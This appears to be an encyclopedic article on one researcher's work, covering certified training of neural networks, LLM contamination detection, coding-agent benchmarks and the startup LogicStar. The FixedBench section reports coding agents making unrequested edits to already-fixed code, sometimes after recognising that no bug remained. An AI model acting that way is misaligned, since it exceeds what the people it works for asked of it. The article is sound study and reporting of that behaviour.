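Better training can help only if suitable weights exist. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023), joint first authors Baader and Müller and their colleagues studied which functions can be computed by ReLU networks that a given relaxation analyses exactly. For functions of one variable, tighter relaxations can exactly analyse networks for more functions, and sometimes exponentially more networks for the same function, which gives training more solutions to find.

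Even the triangle relaxation, the tightest for single neurons, cannot exactly analyse any network that computes certain simple functions of several variables. These functions are convex, non-decreasing and piecewise linear, and include max(x1, x2), the larger of two numbers. No training method can remove this limit, which is a further argument for joint constraints like those in PRIMA.

The result applies only to exact analysis. The ETH thesis *Expressivity of Certified Neural Networks* (2024) explains that networks that Box can certify can approximate any continuous function on a bounded, closed region, though not with a single hidden layer. In principle, a network can therefore be both accurate and certifiable by Box. The theorem does not guarantee that such a network will be a practical size or that training will find it.

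### Gaussian loss smoothing

If jumps and poor local optima spoil training with tight relaxations, smoothing the loss should help. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024), Balauca, Müller and colleagues replaced the loss at the current weights with its average over weights with added Gaussian noise. Stefan Balauca, of INSAIT in Sofia, led the work, and the other coauthors were Mao, Baader, Fischer and Vechev. The journal TMLR published the paper in 2025.

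They proved that the averaged loss has no jumps and that its local optima are less sharp. In the example with output ReLU(x + w) + 1, the bound now changes gradually around w = 0. The gradient just to the left of that point is no longer zero, so training can recover. There must be enough noise to remove the bad optima, but not so much that it also removes the good ones.

Nobody can compute the average exactly, so they tried two approximations. PGPE draws random changes to the weights, measures the loss after adding and after subtracting each one, and estimates the gradient from the differences. It needs no derivatives, so it works with any relaxation, but it is very slow. RGS averages the gradients at two random points and is up to 40 times faster, but it does not provably follow the smoothed loss when the original loss has jumps, so the theory only partly covers RGS.

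On a small three-layer network at 2/255, PGPE reversed the ranking of Box and DeepPoly. Certified accuracy with ordinary gradients was 37.69% for Box and 36.72% for DeepPoly, compared with 34.09% and 38.95% with PGPE. Only the PGPE runs started from an adversarially trained network, so smoothing may not account for the whole difference. On a larger five-layer network, DeepPoly with RGS reached 59.34%, three points above MTL-IBP, a method that takes a weighted average of the IBP and adversarial losses.

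This supports the explanation by Jovanović and colleagues, but smoothing hasn't yet produced the best networks. Training the standard seven-layer network with DeepPoly takes too much computation, and Box-based methods certify more than 63% of images on that network. At 8/255, smoothing did worse even on the small network, where DeepPoly with PGPE certified 22.19% of images and Box with ordinary gradients certified 25.72%. Balauca and colleagues say it is unknown whether jumps, roughness and sensitivity are the only causes of the puzzle.

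### The 2026 re-evaluation

Each of these methods has many settings, and most papers report a single hand-tuned configuration. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned four methods with the same automated search, running 300 trials per method on each benchmark. They kept every configuration that no other beat on both standard and certified accuracy. The table compares published results on CIFAR-10 with a retuned configuration of each method. CROWN-IBP is an older method that uses Box inside the network and tighter bounds at the output.

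| Method | Radius | Published standard / certified accuracy | Retuned standard / certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 2/255 | 66.84% / 52.85% | 71.40% / 55.54% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2/255 | 71.52% / 53.97% | 76.78% / 59.86% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 79.24% / 62.84% | 81.96% / 64.11% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 48.94% / 34.97% | 52.59% / 35.09% |
| CROWN-IBP | 8/255 | 46.29% / 33.38% | 55.11% / 33.77% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 52.38% / 35.13% | 54.93% / 34.96% |

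The older methods had clearly suffered from poor tuning, partly because later papers had dropped a gradual transition from the ordinary loss to the certified one. At 8/255, retuned IBP does as well as SABR did in its original paper, which removes SABR's published advantage. The four methods perform about equally at this radius, and IBP and CROWN-IBP lead where standard accuracy is high. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled. Their comparison leaves out SortNet, whose certified accuracy of 40.39% is about five points above the best they list.

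SABR's advantage over IBP at 2/255 has held up much better, and is still more than ten points in standard accuracy and more than eight in certified accuracy. At small radii, on both CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, SABR is the strongest method for users who want high standard accuracy, while MTL-IBP is slightly better for those who care most about certified accuracy. SABR had also been undertuned, and with more tuning its certified accuracy on TinyImageNet rose from 20.46% to 28.86%, a much larger gain than STAPS had brought.

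All the numbers in the table are probably too high. Researchers in this field commonly tune their settings on the test images, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable. When they tuned on separate images instead, the results on CIFAR-10 were almost always worse. (Holding images back may also have left fewer for training, which could explain part of the drop.)

SABR networks also take a lot of computing to verify. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained SABR with its published settings for radius 2/255, a fast incomplete verifier certified 46.29% of images, compared with the 62.84% that MN-BaB had certified in the original paper. Fully verifying their selected SABR networks at this radius took 1,585 hours of computing. Shorter time limits cut this to 227 hours without changing the comparison, and they recommend that future work aim for networks that take less computing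 to verify.

### Safety-critical use

In the SABR paper's ethics statement, Müller and colleagues warned that the best benchmark results do not necessarily show enough robustness for safety-critical applications, and that they could give practitioners "a false sense of security". Later figures support this caution. Even after retuning, SABR leaves more than a third of CIFAR-10 test images without a certificate at 2/255, and almost two thirds at 8/255.

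Balauca and colleagues consider very small networks a more realistic application. They name aircraft control and embedded medical devices, where the models are often smaller than those in their experiments and developers could train them with precise relaxations despite the heavy computation required.

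## Coding agents and LogicStar, 2023 to 2026

Müller began working on large language models while several of his papers on certified training were still awaiting publication. On his ETH page, he lists his more recent subjects as contamination detection and decoding, the procedure that turns a model's predictions into text. The same passage refers to 2023 as "this year", so the change probably began then, though he gives no reason for it on the page. In 2024 he and his coauthors published papers on both subjects, as well as two attacks that reconstruct private training data from the gradients participants share in joint training. His first paper on coding agents, *SWT-Bench*, came out the same year.

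### ConStat and SWT-Bench

The questions in a public benchmark are usually on the internet, so a language model may have seen them in training, which can inflate its score. This problem, known as contamination, is usually defined as the presence of test questions in the training data, which outsiders can rarely check. In *ConStat* (2024), Jasper Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev instead defined contamination by its effect, as an inflated score that does not generalize.

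ConStat compares a model's score on the original benchmark with its score on a reference benchmark. The reference can be a rephrased version of the same questions, synthetic questions of the same kind, or another benchmark for the same task. A lower score on the reference may only mean that the reference is harder, so ConStat also uses other models' scores on both. For example, if models scoring 70% on the original usually score 65% on the rephrased questions, but a new model scores 70% and then 50%, about 15 points of its original score do not carry over.

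In the summary published by ETH Zurich, Dekoninck and colleagues report high levels of contamination in Mistral, Llama and Yi models and in the top three models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. They consider a model contaminated if its score does not generalize beyond the test, even if nobody can show that it was trained on the test questions. Training on those questions does not count as contamination if the model learned something general from them.

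SWT-Bench is about whether a single bug fix can be trusted. Niels Mündler, Müller, Jingxuan He and Vechev gave coding agents real bug reports and asked them to write tests that reproduce the bugs. A good test fails on the current code and passes once the bug is fixed. If a function crashes on an empty list, for example, the test calls it with an empty list. The same test can then filter out proposed fixes on which it still fails.

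LogicStar reports on its homepage, *Transform your SDLC [software development life cycle] with agents*, that fixes passing the filter are correct about twice as often as unfiltered ones. This figure does not measure how many correct fixes the filter rejects. A test also gives much weaker evidence than the proofs in Müller's earlier work, since a fix that passes may still fail on other inputs.

### The founding of LogicStar

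LogicStar aimed to turn this kind of checking into a product. In April 2024, the month Müller's doctorate ended, LogicStar (2024) announced a platform that would reproduce bugs in a mock version of a customer's application and test AI-written fixes there. A TechCrunch article that LogicStar (2025) reposted dates the founding later, to the summer of 2024. The formal launch announcement, LogicStar's *Agentic AI from INSAIT and ETH Zurich* (2024), came in December.

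INSAIT, the research institute in Sofia that Vechev founded, lists four founders of LogicStar: Boris Paskalev as chief executive, Müller as chief technology officer, Veselin Raychev as chief architect and Vechev as adviser. The other three had previously built DeepCode, which used AI to find faults in code. The security company Snyk bought DeepCode and now sells its technology as Snyk Code.

On 4 February 2025, LogicStar (2025) announced that it had raised $3 million in a round led by the venture capital firm Northzone. The company promised agents that would reproduce problems, test solutions and propose fixes "without the need for human oversight". It also claimed that existing agents failed on more than 95% of issues in enterprise code bases.

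That November, Müller argued for automated maintenance in a LogicStar post he signed alone, *Closing the Agentic Coding Loop with Self-Healing Software* (2025). He relied mainly on a Carnegie Mellon study of more than 800 code repositories whose developers had adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool. The developers added three to five times as much code in the first month, but their speed returned to its original level after two months. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by about 30% and code complexity by about 40%, and both stayed high. Programmers call such problems technical debt because they make later changes slower and more expensive.

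Müller argues that agents must relearn the codebase for every task, so writing new code is often easier for them than reusing what is there. Human reviewers then face larger changes and miss more bugs. He proposes software that finds, fixes and checks its own faults, with a permanent map of the codebase so that agents don't have to start afresh. LogicStar was selling such a system at the time. The Carnegie Mellon figures support his explanation, but they are not evidence that more automation would solve the problem.

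He also wrote that coding agents accounted for roughly 20% of public pull requests (proposed code changes) on GitHub. His source was *Agents in the Wild*, a LogicStar dashboard that he built with Christian Mürtz. The dashboard now shows a share of 5 to 10%. Since May 2025, it has counted about 2.9 million pull requests by agents out of 37.5 million, or 8%. Excluding conventional bots, such as those that update software dependencies, raises this to 12%. The share may have been higher when he wrote the post.

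The post does not discuss AI regulation or catastrophic risks from AI. No views of his on either subject have turned up in his papers, profile pages or company posts, apart from the ethics statements in his verification papers.

### FixedBench

An agent that maintains software without supervision will often receive reports of bugs that somebody has already fixed, and it should then leave the code alone. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler et al., May 2026) introduced FixedBench to test whether agents do. Thibaud Gloaguen of ETH was the first author, and Müller, Raychev and Vechev were among the coauthors.

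They randomly chose 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports, screened by human engineers, from Python projects. They applied the developers' own fix to each project, then gave the agent the original report. The agent passed if it changed no executable code, although it could add tests, comments or documentation. In the main experiment, the agent could run the code and see the project's full history, where the latest entry was the fix.

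The five models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-122B. They made needless edits in 35 to 65% of cases. These rates may not hold for newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Gloaguen and colleagues then varied the instructions for two of the models. The table shows how often each correctly left the code alone.

| Instruction added to the bug report | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
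|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the codebase to address this | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug; if it is not there, report that and change nothing; otherwise fix it | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Telling the agents to reproduce the bug did not help by itself, and it made GPT-5.4 mini worse. Giving them explicit permission to change nothing helped, and it did no measurable harm when the bug was still there. Sonnet 4.6 fixed 72.5% of such bugs with this permission and 72.0% without it.

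Raising GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased correct abstention only from 61.5% to 65.8%, which is within the margin of error. Even when the repository contained a test for the fixed bug that the agent could run, Sonnet 4.6 left the code unchanged in only 72.7% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 70.0%.

The records of what Sonnet 4.6 did suggest why. Without added instructions, it had checked the project's history in 64% of the runs in which it correctly held back, compared with 31% of the runs in which it made needless edits. But it also recognized that the bug was gone in about a quarter of the runs with needless edits, and changed the code anyway. The last two instructions in the table led it to recognize a fixed bug about equally often, in 79.5% and 81.0% of runs, yet the rates of correct abstention were 15 points apart. (Another model, GPT-5.4, classified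 most of these records. It agreed fairly well with human readers, but not perfectly.)

Sonnet 4.6 fixed a similar, unreported problem in 87% of the runs where it made needless edits. FixedBench counts any change to executable code as a failure, whether it breaks the program or adds a harmless safeguard, so it measures how often agents do unrequested work but not how much damage they do.

Permission to abstain made agents less likely to edit the code when a bug was only partly fixed. For 150 tasks, Gloaguen and colleagues replaced the developers' fix with a faulty one from a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, so the agent still had work to do. GPT-5.4 mini edited the code in only 22.7% of these cases without added instructions, and in 6.4% when told that it could abstain. For Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 29.3% and 18.7%.

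Few of the lost edits would have worked. With the permission, GPT-5.4 mini's rate of successful repairs fell from 5.3% to 2.9% and Sonnet 4.6's from 8.7% to 6.0%, but 150 tasks are too few to be sure of differences this small. The greater danger is probably that an agent wrongly reports a bug as fixed and somebody closes the report. The faulty fix reduced successful repairs much more than the permission did. With no earlier fix in place, the two models repaired 24.4% and 27.3% of the same bugs.

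Gloaguen and colleagues call the tendency to edit working code an action bias. They think it probably comes from reinforcement learning, in which nearly all the tasks require a change to the code, and they argue that training should reward verification as well as patches. This explanation is plausible and fits the strong effect of permission, but they did not train a model to test it. They also leave open how to reduce the bias without making agents too passive about half-fixed bugs.

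### Other studies of coding agents

Benchmarks like SWE-bench draw on a few popular projects, which models may know from training. In 2025, Konstantinos Vergopoulos, Müller and Vechev published a way to generate such benchmarks automatically from a wider range of repositories. The resulting benchmarks include SWA-Bench, which LogicStar lists in *We Study Where Agents Fail. Then We Design Around It* (2026). According to LogicStar's summary of the findings, the best agent depends on the mix of tasks, so a ranking on one set of projects may not hold for another.

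Many developers now write an AGENTS.md file, which tells agents how to build and test a project and where to find things. The FixedBench team tested these files in an earlier 2026 paper, comparing agents given no file, a file written by a language model, or a file written by the developers. The files raised running costs by about 20%, according to LogicStar, and did not consistently help agents complete more tasks.

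Other researchers have had better results. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 124 pull requests in which an AGENTS.md file reduced running time and the amount of text the agent produced, and other work in which carefully refined files helped agents solve more tasks. The paper's own experiments with out-of-date files suggest that success rates don't reflect all of a file's effects. When a file gave an old location for a project's tests, agents followed it in 78 of 80 runs. They nearly always fixed the bug anyway, but one model needed about two extra steps per run, and no agent corrected the file.

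*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, October 2026), which Müller co-authored, returns to the question of whether agents can write good tests. This time an agent receives only a program's written specification, with a median length of over 5,000 words, and has to write a complete set of tests for the program. The researchers made an average of 74 mutants of each of the 165 programs, which are copies with one deliberate fault. The agent's score is the share of mutants that its tests catch.

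One specification, for example, requires a command to accept several file paths, and a mutant ignores all but the first. Claude Opus 5 wrote a test with two paths and caught the fault. GPT-5.6 Sol tested only one path and missed it.

Claude Opus 5 did best overall but caught only 55.5% of the mutants, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 50.1%. The other four models stayed below 40%. The agents' test suites were often too small and left out the combinations of inputs that would have exposed the faults. Misunderstanding the specifications was not the main problem, since the correct program passed 96% of Opus 5's tests, and programs that Opus 5 wrote from the specifications passed 92% of the reference tests. Giving agents the finished program to experiment with did not raise their scores.

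Egashira and colleagues conclude that fully autonomous development of new software will remain out of reach until agents can write stronger tests. However, they designed the benchmark's mutants to be hard to catch, and for 73% of them only one reference test does so, out of a median of 679 per program. A test suite could miss many of these mutants and still catch most larger faults. Extra reasoning effort helps on this benchmark, unlike on FixedBench. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 31.3% at low effort to 46.5% at the highest setting, at about five times the cost.

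LogicStar lists two further benchmarks among its research, BaxBench and CodeTaste, but Müller is not an author of either. BaxBench tests whether AI-written server software is secure. *CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) measures how closely agents match 100 large refactorings by human developers, where refactoring means reorganizing code without changing what it does. The best agent scored 69.6% with detailed instructions, but none reached 8% when told only which area to improve. A low score does not prove bad judgement, since there may be several good ways to reorganize the same code. LogicStar's *Beyond SWE-bench* (2026) nevertheless took the gap as evidence that deciding what to change is now harder for agents than writing the change.

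### From fixing bugs to measuring agents

LogicStar's business moved in the same direction. By December 2026 it was measuring the agents its clients already used, from any supplier, and helping clients set up new ones. It no longer presented itself mainly as the maker of a bug-fixing agent. Clients had to approve its own agents' work before it reached the code, a clear change from the promise of February 2025.

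By then the company had raised $6 million from Northzone, BEK Ventures and individual investors. Its homepage names only Paskalev, Müller and Vechev as founders, although the launch announcements also included Raychev and the FixedBench paper still gave LogicStar as his affiliation. The company does not explain the omission.

LogicStar publishes results from three clients, all measured by LogicStar itself. For a medium-sized software company, it analysed 865 pull requests and found that about one in ten had shipped a severe bug. It judged human review redundant for 78% of them and built a classifier that let half go through without human review. LogicStar describes this as safe but does not say how many severe bugs got through afterwards.

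At a larger software company, LogicStar traced 51 severe bugs. The client's AI reviewer caught 58% of them, human reviewers caught another 22%, and 20% reached users. Without the human reviewers, about twice as many would have reached users, so the case for removing human review depends on the client. For the Swiss newspaper NZZ, LogicStar turned 15,000 code review comments into 117 rules. It reports that these rules detected more than 300 problems that developers later fixed, but does not say how many false alarms they raised.

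Two company posts from November 2026 discuss when an agent should act alone. LogicStar's *Blog* describes a system in which fixed rules decide whether to accept a change, with stricter checks where a mistake could do more damage. A person steps in only when the agent gets stuck. The other post reports a small test of a problem close to the one in FixedBench. An agent without permission to edit anything investigated 19 change requests before writing any code. It went ahead with nine of the ten changes the developers wanted and held back seven of the nine they had already declined. With so few requests, the true error rates could be much higher or lower.
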